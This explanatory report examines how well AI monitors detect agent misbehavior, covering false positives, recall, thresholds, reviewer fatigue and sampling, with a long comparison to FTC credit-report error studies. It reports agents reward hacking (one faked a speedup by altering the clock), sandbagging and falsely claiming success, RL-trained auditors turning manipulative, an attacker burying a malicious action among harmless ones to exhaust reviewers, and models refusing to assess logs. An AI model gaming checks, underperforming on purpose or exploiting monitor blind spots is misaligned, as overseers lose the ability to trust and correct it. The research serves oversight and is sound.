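Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran the test in October with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson left METR's prompt nearly unchanged to keep the results comparable. The comparison omits two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, because they refused to assess the logs under that prompt.

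Newer models seem to have improved at spotting reward hacking but hardly at spotting sandbagging. One likely reason is that cheating leaves evidence in the agent's code, while deliberately poor work can look like ordinary poor work. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its monitors, the monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but not noticeably worse at detecting reward hacking.

Recall may be lower in real use than both figures suggest. METR found much of the reward hacking by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", which favors conspicuous cases. The dataset also has only 103 examples that arose without prompting. METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that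 these examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript.

The dataset is also too small to show whether a monitor could reach the low false positive rates that rare misbehavior requires. A 5% rate would produce about 51 wrong flags on the 1,014 benign transcripts, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. But a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%, about three times the rate needed for 50% precision in the worked example.

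Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case. They had to sift through more false alarms as they tried to catch more cases. A failure in METR's original test suggests why. An agent asked to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that the program only appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 and described the agent's changes as valid optimizations. A threshold low enough to catch it would have flagged every transcript. METR also found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which leaves few useful thresholds.

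Estimating prevalence is easier because researchers do not need to know which flags are wrong, only roughly how many. If they know a monitor's error rates, they can correct for them:

estimated base rate = (share of sessions flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 14% of sessions. We can calculate that 10% of sessions contain misbehavior, even though about a third of the flags are wrong.

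Estimating prevalence from the flag rate works poorly when misbehavior is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor, with a 5% false positive rate, flags 5.09% of sessions, and nearly all of those flags are false positives. If its real false positive rate were 5.1%, the formula would give an estimate of 0.21%, twice the true figure. Hall and Thompson's favorable conclusion about prevalence is therefore most convincing for behavior that is fairly common.

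### How many flags can people review?

METR chose 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false positives, given the size of its evaluations and the time available, not because it considered that rate accurate enough. An evaluation with 1,000 benign runs would give them about 50 false alarms to read, compared with about 50,000 in the worked example. If a team read 50 flags a week, as Anthropic's researchers did, it would need almost 20 years to read all the flags in that example. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would still need nearly two years.

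Reviewers can find more false alarms in the same number of reviews if the alarms are better ordered. Yan and colleagues trained a system to rank alarms so that reviewers see the likeliest false ones first, using sessions known to be safe as examples. When reviewers could read only 5% of the alarms, this ranking found a third more of the false ones than the best existing method they tested. Raising the monitor's threshold would not have worked, because false and correct alarms often had similar scores. The ranking doesn't dismiss any alarm before someone has reviewed it, but a team that uses it to clear false alarms may reach the correct ones last.

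People may not read flags carefully even when they have time to read them all. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms if most were false, even at a site with only a few a day. Studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false, but Axelsson noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Very few flags could also cause problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that people who review only rare anomalies may lose their sense of what normal behavior looks like.

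Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used simulated reviewers to model what happens if people tire as their workload grows. A guard (a monitor that decides which actions need human approval) scored 125 agent actions, many chosen to be difficult. Each reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

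| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds to three-quarters of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse with load. It is not evidence that real reviewers tire in this way, and the percentages depend on an invented rate of decline and on a guard that performed badly on these difficult cases.

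In another simulation with the model, an attacker exploited false positives by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker had added about 100. Axelsson cites similar advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

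### The dispute over thresholds

Developers disagree about which kind of error to reduce first. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) put precision before recall in OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which comments on bugs in proposed changes. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches nothing, so they accepted a modest loss of recall to produce comments that developers would trust.

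The article's evidence is suggestive but limited. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or make a change that was not needed. The article also gives no figures on how many people abandon a noisy reviewer. A mistaken comment about a bug is also easier to ignore than a block or a suspended account, because a developer can dismiss it in seconds.

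The reason to accept more false alarms is the harm a miss can do. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can recall data once an agent has sent it to an outsider, so a flag that arrives afterwards may be correct but useless. One calculation in Turan's study treats letting through the most dangerous kind of action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Before allowing for fatigue, the best policy by that measure was to send almost everything to a person. Turan chose the ratio, and a lower one would have favored fewer reviews. The fatigue model weakens the case for that policy, because a tired reviewer also misses dangerous actions.

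Trębacz and colleagues put precision first in some settings, but for the automatic checks used in training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are oversensitive. They warn, however, that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after a flag. In a test of agents that operate computers, *CURA* (2026) found that stopping every flagged run reduced the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing those runs to someone else avoided that loss, but someone has to be available to take them. An automatic second-stage check costs less. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's check withdrew 95% of wrong flags and 11% of correct ones. At those rates, the monitor with a 5% false positive rate in the worked example would go from 950 correct and 49,950 wrong flags to about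 850 and 2,500. Precision would rise from 2% to about 25%, but the system would miss roughly 100 more cases of misbehavior.

A threshold that works for one agent may not work for another. When *CURA* applied its monitor to runs by a more advanced agent without adjusting the threshold, the false alarm rate tripled. In the worked example, tripling the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 1.2% would cut precision from 19% to 7%, even with no change in how often the agents misbehaved.

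## Why do monitors mistake honest failure or permitted action for misbehavior?

Weak monitors often react to surface signs instead of checking what the agent did. Training can also reward monitors for flagging agents, and a monitor may lack the record that would show an action was permitted. In other cases, the monitor has the facts, but people disagree about whether they amount to misbehavior. The threshold determines how many flags a monitor raises, but it doesn't explain these errors and disagreements.

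### Honest failures that look like cheating

Kezendirane built the order task to test whether monitors can tell an honest failure from a manipulated score. In the main version, the agent must match four orders and ignore two decoys. Its score is the share of listed orders marked complete. The agent can raise this score by removing an unfinished order from the list or by marking an order complete without citing that order's delivery records.

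A program labels each episode by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the simulator, confirming that the results match, and checking the actions for either of the two known tricks. It then repairs the final state by restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the trick had inflated it. An episode with wrong results but no trick is an honest failure, even if its visible score is perfect.

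This repair distinguishes the three episodes with identical scores described earlier, one honest and two manipulated. Relying on the agents' final reports would be misleading, because the honest agent's report overstates its accuracy, while the report of the agent that removed three orders is literally true.

The main test used 60 episodes from an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They included 14 attempts at manipulation, 35 honest failures, 9 honest successes and two episodes involving a different trick, which Kezendirane excluded. The monitors were the same 8B model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google. One prompt limited manipulation to the two known tricks and listed honest mistakes that do not count. A broader prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress.

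| Monitor | Attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, narrow prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
| 8B model, broad prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini, narrow prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini, broad prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules, no AI model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

With the narrow prompt, only 13 of the 8B monitor's 37 flags were correct, a precision of 35%. The broad prompt removed every false positive, but the monitor then missed 10 of the 14 attempts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports the same trade-off between misses and false alarms across most of the monitors it tested. Gemini came closer to avoiding both errors. With the broad prompt, it flagged more than twice as many attempts as the 8B monitor and raised one false positive.

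Fourteen attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall with the broad prompt runs from 39% to 84%, and that for its false positive rate on honest failures runs from 1% to 15%. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 test runs compared with 2 of 10 for the 8B model. Because the two models also differ in size, design and training data, Kezendirane does not attribute the whole difference in their monitoring results to capability.

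A second study, with 300 episodes from an even smaller agent, suggests that inflated scores don't explain the 8B monitor's false positives. Using the narrow prompt, the monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was lower than true progress because the agent had done work without marking it complete, so there was no inflated score for the monitor to react to. It seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate, and only somewhat more often when the work failed.

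The 8B monitor's best result was a perfect score on 25 episodes in which the agent padded its list with extra orders and 25 honest ones, but even that score depended on a misreading. The monitor pointed to the right event every time but described it as the removal of required orders. When Kezendirane gave the monitor a summary of each change alongside the log, the monitor still flagged all the padded episodes but also flagged 15 of the honest ones. An operator could not have predicted these false positives from the monitor's earlier accuracy.

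Gemini made the opposite mistake and flagged none of the 25 padded episodes, even with the broad prompt, which covered them, and even though its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. In one setup it also flagged 7 of the 25 honest episodes, so its low false positive rate in the main test may not hold elsewhere.

Larger models also rely on surface signs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked AI judges whether agents in simulated customer service had completed their tasks. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. The judges rated a task as more complete when the agent confidently said it had finished, whether or not it had. In another set of tasks, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to apps, and tended to treat longer, more complex lists as evidence of success. Their best AUROC for separating false claims of success from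 honest failures was 0.54, close to chance. A simple classifier trained on labeled lists reached 0.95, so the lists contained useful evidence.

Advani's judges assessed task completion, not misbehavior. But a monitor with the same bias would treat an agent that openly reports a failure more harshly than one that falsely claims success.

### Training that rewards accusation

Training can also teach a monitor to accuse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors, which are AI models that question another model (the target) to uncover unwanted behavior. They began with two simple rewards. One increased with how concerning the investigation's results appeared. The other was a yes-or-no reward for investigations of targets with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions.

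Auditors learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Those trained on the concern score began pressing targets for confessions, and those trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

Neither reward gave the auditor a good reason to clear a target. Alarming results raise a concern score whether or not they are justified. And if every target has something to hide, the auditor never sees one it should clear.

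Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that proved harder to exploit. They still had to add harmless targets to keep false positives low. In the best version, harmless targets made up half of the training, which evidently did not prevent the auditor from investigating the others well. It scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives. Its audit quality score was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it was built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

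The result applies only partly to monitors, because a monitor that reads a finished transcript can't provoke the behavior it reports, as an auditor can. But a developer who trains a monitor mostly on examples of misbehavior, or rewards it only for catches, leaves out the same lesson.

Balanced training data does not prevent every error. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to detect reward hacking on five datasets with roughly equal numbers of hacking and clean examples, then tested it on a sixth, repeating this with each dataset left out in turn. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90 but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on one dataset. It also made some of the model's errors much more confident. When those errors are false flags, a reviewer who treats a high suspicion score as strong evidence would find them the hardest to recognize as wrong.

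### Permission that the monitor misses or cannot see

A refund or a deletion can look the same whether or not someone authorized it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, in one version of a case the agent has an active delegation to issue a refund, and in another someone has revoked it. Three security experts who had the relevant facts labeled 200 such versions independently and all agreed on 186, which suggests that the answer was usually clear to them.

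Jing and colleagues tested eight monitors that approve or block actions, and two of them judged all 160 test versions correctly. One of the two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, did much worse on 1,215 requests drawn from public examples of formal access policies. It wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23%. In one case, a user asked to see an expense she had submitted. The policy gave submitters the rights of editors, and editors the rights of viewers, but the monitor missed this indirect permission. The other monitor with a perfect score on the first test, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly denied only 10 requests under the same policies.

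Some actions were blocked because of formatting failures rather than any judgment about permission. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its findings and evidence in a structured form. In 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run, the software could not read the answer and blocked the action by default. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved this. Of the 80 permitted actions, 68 or 69 then went through, up from between 10 and 13. A log that records only "blocked" would make these formatting failures look like findings of misbehavior.

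Even a monitor that interprets policies perfectly may flag a permitted action if it has no record of the permission. Anthropic designed auto mode to trust only the current code repository by default. Until a user lists the company's own servers and storage as trusted, sending files there may look like a data leak. Auto mode also blocks an agent from sharing a script through GitHub Gist, a service for posting snippets of code, because the user might consider the script confidential. Users who don't consider it confidential will see the block as a false positive.

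Anthropic found that the monitor sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one, which Anthropic counts as a mistake. A monitor that ignored earlier approvals would avoid those misses, but it would also block actions that users had meant their approval to cover.

Giving the monitor the whole transcript is not a reliable solution. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the monitor performed worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence.

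Records that the agent did not write are more promising. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected evidence from the systems that run and score tests of agents. In one test, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent solved the problem from the records, another copied a published answer file, and both received the same reward. A check of the final answer alone could not have distinguished them.

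*BenchShield* reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. A detector given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The difference is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks in which inspecting the test files could not settle whether the agent had cheated. Even with the extra records, *BenchShield* wrongly labeled 3 of 84 honest runs as violations and left 10 undecided.

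### Disagreements about the rule

Two people with the same complete record may still disagree about whether a flag is wrong. Zheng and colleagues had to relabel the runs they collected because the original benchmarks had different rules for what counted as reward hacking. The rules differed on failed attempts to cheat, minor breaches of a restriction, and agents that abandoned a cheat and then solved the task properly.

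*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the wording. In this benchmark, agents build models that predict values in a table. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decide whether each run involved reward hacking.

The judges' instructions cover both deliberate exploitation and "ordinary optimization" that produces a model fitted to the flawed public score, so an agent can meet the definition without trying to cheat. But under Kezendirane's labels, a misleading score is an honest failure unless the agent used one of the listed tricks.

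When an agent tries a shortcut but leaves it out of its final submission, the judges in *BAITBENCH* record a concern about the process, not reward hacking. But the agents' instructions forbid them to use the test answers except through the official scoring program, so a monitor that enforced those instructions would flag some runs that the benchmark counts as clean. *BenchShield* likewise treats a forbidden attempt as a violation even if it doesn't affect the reward.

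The most difficult task to judge used coin flips as the correct answers, so a model can score above 50% only by luck or by fitting the particular test. The smallest version has only 20 test rows, so a model that guesses at random has a 13% chance of getting at least 65% right. If an agent tries ten unrelated models and keeps the best, that chance rises to about 76%. Keeping the best-scoring model is ordinary practice, but in this task it also makes the reported score misleading.

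Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49 of the 420 coin-flip runs, and GPT-5.4 flagged 88. Across the whole benchmark, the two judges gave the same label to 93.6% of runs. On the coin-flip task, their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.52. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different thresholds for noise. Many of the 39 extra flags therefore can't clearly be called right or wrong until someone decides how much improvement over 50% an agent may report.

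*Incident-Arena* (2026), another set of test tasks for agents, shows a similar pattern. Its AI judges agreed more on which runs were more suspicious than others than on which runs deserved the label, and one judge applied the label far more often than the rest.

### Which remedy fits which error

A better model helps most when the monitor has the evidence but misreads it. Quan and colleagues gave six models the same prompt, threshold and set of about 5,000 responses to judge. The false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of that difference came from the threshold, because GPT-5 Nano gave high suspicion scores to many clean responses, and a higher threshold would have removed some of its false positives. But GPT-5 Nano was also worse at ranking misbehavior above clean responses, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.96.

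A second reviewer model can increase false positives if it can add flags. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard to approve each request, the pair avoided the one wrong approval that Qwen had made alone, but rejected 171 more permitted requests. Auto mode's second stage reduces false positives because it can only withdraw a block.

A monitor that cannot see a permission or a crucial event needs more evidence, but a weak monitor may use that evidence badly. In Kezendirane's main test, adding the summary of changes raised the 8B monitor's false positives on honest failures from 10 to 20 of 35. Quan and colleagues found that removing the agent's reasoning from transcripts raised a small model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.98 to 0.95. When developers know exactly which conduct to look for, fixed rules may use the evidence better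 than either kind of model. Kezendirane's two rules caught every known trick with one false positive, though they missed all 25 padded episodes.

Only a clearer rule can resolve a disagreement about what counts as misbehavior. A developer can specify whether failed attempts count, how long an approval lasts and how much of a reported score may be due to luck. The rule also has to cover conduct that nobody listed in advance. Kezendirane's narrow prompt clearly limited misbehavior to two tricks, so Gemini followed it correctly when it did not flag the padding. The broad prompt covered padding, but Gemini still did not flag it, which suggests that a general rule also needs worked examples and a monitor able to apply them.

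## How can false positives be measured when nobody holds the true answer?

To calculate a monitor's error rate, someone must decide which sessions really contained misbehavior, and there is no authoritative record to check against. Credit reporting has the same problem. The lender, the bureau and the consumer may each give a different account of a payment, and each has a stake in the answer. *Consumer Credit* (Hillman, 2003), a statement to the Senate from Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the available information was not enough to assess the overall accuracy of credit reports. Later that year Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the question. The FTC helped consumers look for errors in their reports, had them file disputes and checked what the bureaus changed.

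### Why the FTC redesigned its pilots

The first pilot, described in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act* (2006), had 30 participants. Seven said they had found errors and would dispute them, but only two took any action, even though the researchers had given everyone full instructions. Of the three whose errors might have affected their credit, one filed a dispute. A study that counted only filed disputes would have missed most of the errors that people believed they had found.

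In the second pilot, which had 128 participants, the research team wrote the dispute letters and supplied addressed, stamped envelopes. At least 12 of the 15 people who alleged a significant error filed disputes. The bureaus made all the requested changes for seven of them, some for three and none for two. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008) counted errors as confirmed only for the seven who got every change, a rate of 5.5%. Including the three who got some changes would have raised the rate to 7.8%.

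Both pilots also attracted too many people with good credit. In the second, 64% of participants had scores of 750 or more, compared with 41% of consumers nationally. People with low scores find more to dispute. Half of the ten participants with scores under 610 alleged a significant error, compared with only 4 of the 27 with scores between 690 and 749. The likely reason, according to Smith, Staten and colleagues (2018) in *Credit usage, payment behavior, and the accuracy of consumer credit files*, is that each account is another chance for a mistake, and late payments and debt collection carry the highest risk. A sample with too few low-scoring people therefore makes credit reports look more accurate than they are.

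### How the 2012 study worked

The main study in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) began with a random list of about 200,000 people from the three credit bureaus' files. The FTC divided the list into 25 bands by credit score and set a target for each. People with low scores rarely replied, so the agency sent them more letters and offered them $75 instead of $25. It invited about 28,500 people in ten waves, and 3.9% of those who could be reached took part. The 1,001 participants reviewed 2,968 credit reports.

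Each participant went through the same steps:

1. A trained helper mailed the participant copies of the reports and went through them by phone. The helper cleared up simple misunderstandings, such as an unfamiliar company name on a familiar account.
2. If the participant still thought something was wrong, the helper decided whether it was "potentially material", meaning that it belonged to a category of information used to calculate credit scores. A misspelled address did not qualify.
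3. The helper drafted a dispute letter to each bureau concerned, and the participant signed and mailed it.
4. Analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, recalculated the score on a saved copy of the original report as if every claim were true.
5. At least eight weeks later, the helper obtained new reports and checked which disputed items had changed.
6. If a bureau had made only some of the changes, FICO calculated the score again with just those changes.

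The saved copy mattered because credit reports change constantly. A new loan or an old debt dropping off the file could have changed a score during those eight weeks, and without the copy the researchers would have mistaken that change for the effect of a correction.

### One dataset, several error rates

The study produced at least five figures that could be called the error rate, and each has two versions, one per consumer and one per report.

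| What counts as an error | Consumers (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alleged a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
| A bureau changed at least one disputed item | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| The credit score changed | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| The bureaus changed every disputed item | 97 (9.7%) | 229 (7.7%) |
| The score rose enough to reach a better risk tier for car loans | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

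The highest figure is twelve times the lowest, but all of them are correct because each measures something different. A consumer deciding whether to check their reports might look at the 21%, while a lender who buys a single report might care most about the 2.2%. In its press release, the FTC led with the 5% and added that one in five consumers had an error. The bureaus' trade association titled its response to the same data *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*.

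A company that publishes a false positive rate for a monitor can count every flag that an operator objects to, every flag the company withdraws, or only those that led to a suspended account. It can then divide by actions, sessions or users. The rate is hard to interpret unless the company states what it counted and what it divided by.

The FTC's figures don't cover mistakes in the consumer's favor. The participants tended to dispute information that hurt them, and corrections lowered the score on only 16 of the 2,968 reports. An operator likewise has no reason to report that a monitor overlooked something, so disputes can reveal false positives but provide almost no information about recall.

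### Why an industry-funded study found fewer errors

In 2011 the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC) published a similar study, *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, by Turner, Walker and Varghese. The three largest bureaus had commissioned it, according to American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says*. In the study, 2,338 people reviewed 3,876 credit reports. About 0.5% of the reports moved to a better risk tier after a dispute, roughly a tenth of the FTC's headline figure of 5.2%.

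More than half of that tenfold gap disappears when the FTC's rate is calculated per report, as PERC's was, which makes it 2.2%. Another part comes from unfiled disputes. PERC's participants, who worked alone with a guidebook, saw possible errors in about 19% of reports but disputed items in only about 13%. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy of U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) estimates what would have happened if participants had also disputed the other possible errors they saw and won equally often.

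| Share of reports with | FTC | PERC, as measured | PERC, if everyone had disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score increase | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| An increase of 25 points or more | 2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| A better risk tier | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The adjusted figures are close to the FTC's except for the risk tier, where the two studies used different scores and thresholds. But the adjustment assumes that people who did not dispute had cases as good as those who did. If they held back because they doubted their own claims, the adjustment is too large. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those disputes would have ended.

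The FTC puts more weight on the sample. PERC chose people to match the US census, not the national spread of credit scores, so it had too many participants with good credit. The agency also thinks its helpers found errors that people working alone would have missed. PERC had deliberately avoided helpers, arguing that they might put off people with little time or a strong sense of privacy, and that some participants would call a true but embarrassing debt an error instead of admitting it to a stranger. The worry about putting people off seems exaggerated, since 4.1% of the people PERC contacted took part, hardly more than in the FTC's study. The worry about false claims is harder to dismiss, because neither study could check an alleged error except through the dispute itself.

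### When the dispute process supplies the answer

Researchers in the FTC's study counted an error as "confirmed" if a bureau changed the disputed item, as Mithal, an FTC official, told the Senate. But the FTC acknowledged in a footnote to its report that the researchers observed only the changes.

A bureau may change an item that was correct. Participants used the legal dispute procedure, which requires the bureau to alter or delete information that the furnisher does not confirm in time, so a true record of a late payment can disappear because a lender was slow to answer. Turner and colleagues point out that some furnishers also change whatever a consumer disputes, regardless of their own records. Conversely, a furnisher may confirm its own mistake, and the study then counts the item as accurate.

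The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how lenders handle disputes. If every lender began answering disputes on time, without checking them any better, fewer items would change and the measured error rate would fall, even though the credit reports would be no more accurate.

The bureaus' decisions were an unreliable measure of error because bureaus often disagreed about the same item. Participants disputed 199 items that appeared on exactly two of their reports. Both bureaus sided with the consumer on 44% of these items, both refused on 33%, and they disagreed on 23%. For items on all three reports, the bureaus disagreed 31% of the time. When bureaus disagreed about identical entries, at least one of them must have been wrong. If both bureaus were equally inclined to make changes, the two-bureau figures correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54, which is about as low as the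 agreement between the two AI judges on the coin-flip task in *BAITBENCH*.

The FTC also calculated that if every allegation were true, corrections would have raised the score on 11.6% of reports, rather than 6.6%. The true figure could fall outside this range, because participants may have missed errors and some of the changed items may have been correct. Still, publishing both figures shows readers how much the estimate depends on whom they believe.

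A 2015 follow-up suggests that neither side was always right. The main study had left 165 participants with at least one unresolved item, and the FTC surveyed 121 of them. By then, 37 (31%) accepted that the disputed information was correct, so a sincere allegation, even one made with expert help, does not prove an error. The other 84 still believed that something was wrong, but half of them planned to give up. A database of closed disputes would not distinguish these people from those who had changed their minds.

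The FTC knew about these weaknesses from the start. In 2006 it wrote that using the dispute process appeared to be the only feasible way to run a national study, because establishing the truth of each claim would be enormously difficult and expensive. Establishing whether an AI agent was wrongly flagged is often much cheaper, because the company usually already has the evidence in a log. If the company still counts only withdrawn flags as false positives, it can lower its published false positive rate by rejecting more disputes.

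### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of disputes that end with the flag or record withdrawn or changed. In the FTC's study of credit reports, it was 79% counted by consumer, 70% by report and 55% by individual item. These figures don't measure how many credit reports contain errors, because only people who thought they had found an error filed disputes.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 300 are wrong.

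| Who disputes | How the company decides | Disputes | Flags withdrawn | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Always correctly | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40% of those wrongly flagged, 5% of the others | Always correctly | 155 | 120 | 77% |
| The same people | Keeps half of the wrong flags | 155 | 60 | 39% |
| The same people | Misses its deadline and withdraws everything | 155 | 155 | 100% |

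The monitor is equally accurate in every row. Only the first row's overturn rate matches the share of flags that are wrong, because everyone disputed and the company made no mistakes. Even that rate is not the false positive rate, since calculating that also requires the number of acceptable sessions.

Dividing the withdrawn flags by all flags is unreliable because it treats every undisputed flag as correct. In the second row, this gives 12%, when the true rate is 30%. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen made a similar calculation for the credit industry in 1992. Of the applicants who had been refused credit, 8% asked to see their report, and 3% of those had the refusal reversed. The product, 0.24%, became an estimate of how often errors had caused a refusal. That estimate is valid only if none of the 92% who never asked had been refused because of an error.

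Because people choose what to dispute, the overturn rate can also rise as the measured error rate falls. PERC found fewer errors than the FTC, but its participants' disputes led to changes in 86% of cases, compared with 70% of disputed reports in the FTC's study. One explanation is that people who had to write their own letters pursued only their strongest claims. Disputes are much rarer outside such studies. The CDIA, the credit bureaus' association, cites a government estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers file one, whereas 26% of the FTC's participants did so with help.

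Whether a developer disputes a flag probably depends heavily on the consequences. Few would contest a block that made the agent retry once, but many would contest a suspended account. Someone who did misuse an agent may also have more to gain from a dispute than someone who was wrongly delayed for a minute. It is therefore hard to predict whether a false positive rate estimated from disputes will be too high or too low, and this can change whenever the company makes disputing easier or penalties harsher.

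### Sampling flagged and unflagged sessions

A company can avoid this selection by checking one random sample of the sessions its monitor flagged and another of those it did not. If it has complete logs and its privacy commitments allow the review, it does not need volunteers, so it avoids the low response rate (3.9%) that the FTC had.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions and flags 2,000 of them. The company doesn't know it, but 1,010 of the flags are correct, 990 are wrong, and the monitor missed 110 cases of misbehavior among the 98,000 unflagged sessions. Its recall is about 90%, and its false positive rate is about 1%.

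A random sample of 300 flags is enough to measure the false positive rate fairly well. Reviewers would find that about half are wrong, with a 95% margin of error of roughly six percentage points. That puts the total number of wrong flags between about 880 and 1,100. Nearly all of the 100,000 sessions are acceptable, so the false positive rate is between about 0.9% and 1.1%. If the company instead labeled sessions at random and counted how many of the acceptable ones the monitor had flagged, it would need to label tens of thousands to get a similarly precise estimate.

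Recall is much harder to measure. If the company also checks 300 unflagged sessions, it will probably find no misbehavior at all. That sounds reassuring, but if 1% of the unflagged sessions were misbehavior, a random sample of 300 would still come out clean about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, finding no misbehavior in 300 sampled sessions rules out only rates above about 1%. If 1% of the 98,000 unflagged sessions contained misbehavior, the monitor would have missed 980 cases and caught 1,010, a recall of 51%. The same sample is also compatible with a recall of 100%.

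If a sample of *n* unflagged sessions contains no misses, the true rate of misses among unflagged sessions could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would have to review about 2,600 unflagged sessions and find no misses. But in this example, a sample of that size would contain about three misses on average, so the company would need an even larger one.

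A company can make better use of its reviewers by checking more of the unflagged sessions that scored closest to the threshold, then weighting the results to reflect how common such sessions are. The FTC did something similar when it sent extra letters to people with low credit scores. This helps only if the monitor gave its misses fairly high suspicion scores. The company still has to sample the other unflagged sessions to find misbehavior that the monitor scored as entirely harmless, such as the altered clock in METR's tests.

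If the monitor reads only part of the traffic, the sample of unflagged sessions should include some that the monitor never read. Otherwise, the result will describe only the monitor, not the company's whole system. The company should also sample sessions from many operators, because one user can account for much of the misbehavior, as in Zhang's public collection.

### Who labels the samples, and how

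Reviewers should not know what the monitor decided. If they see its verdict and explanation, they may adopt its reasoning, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the monitor was right. The company can mix flagged and unflagged sessions and remove the flags, scores and explanations. It should also hide whether anyone disputed the flag.

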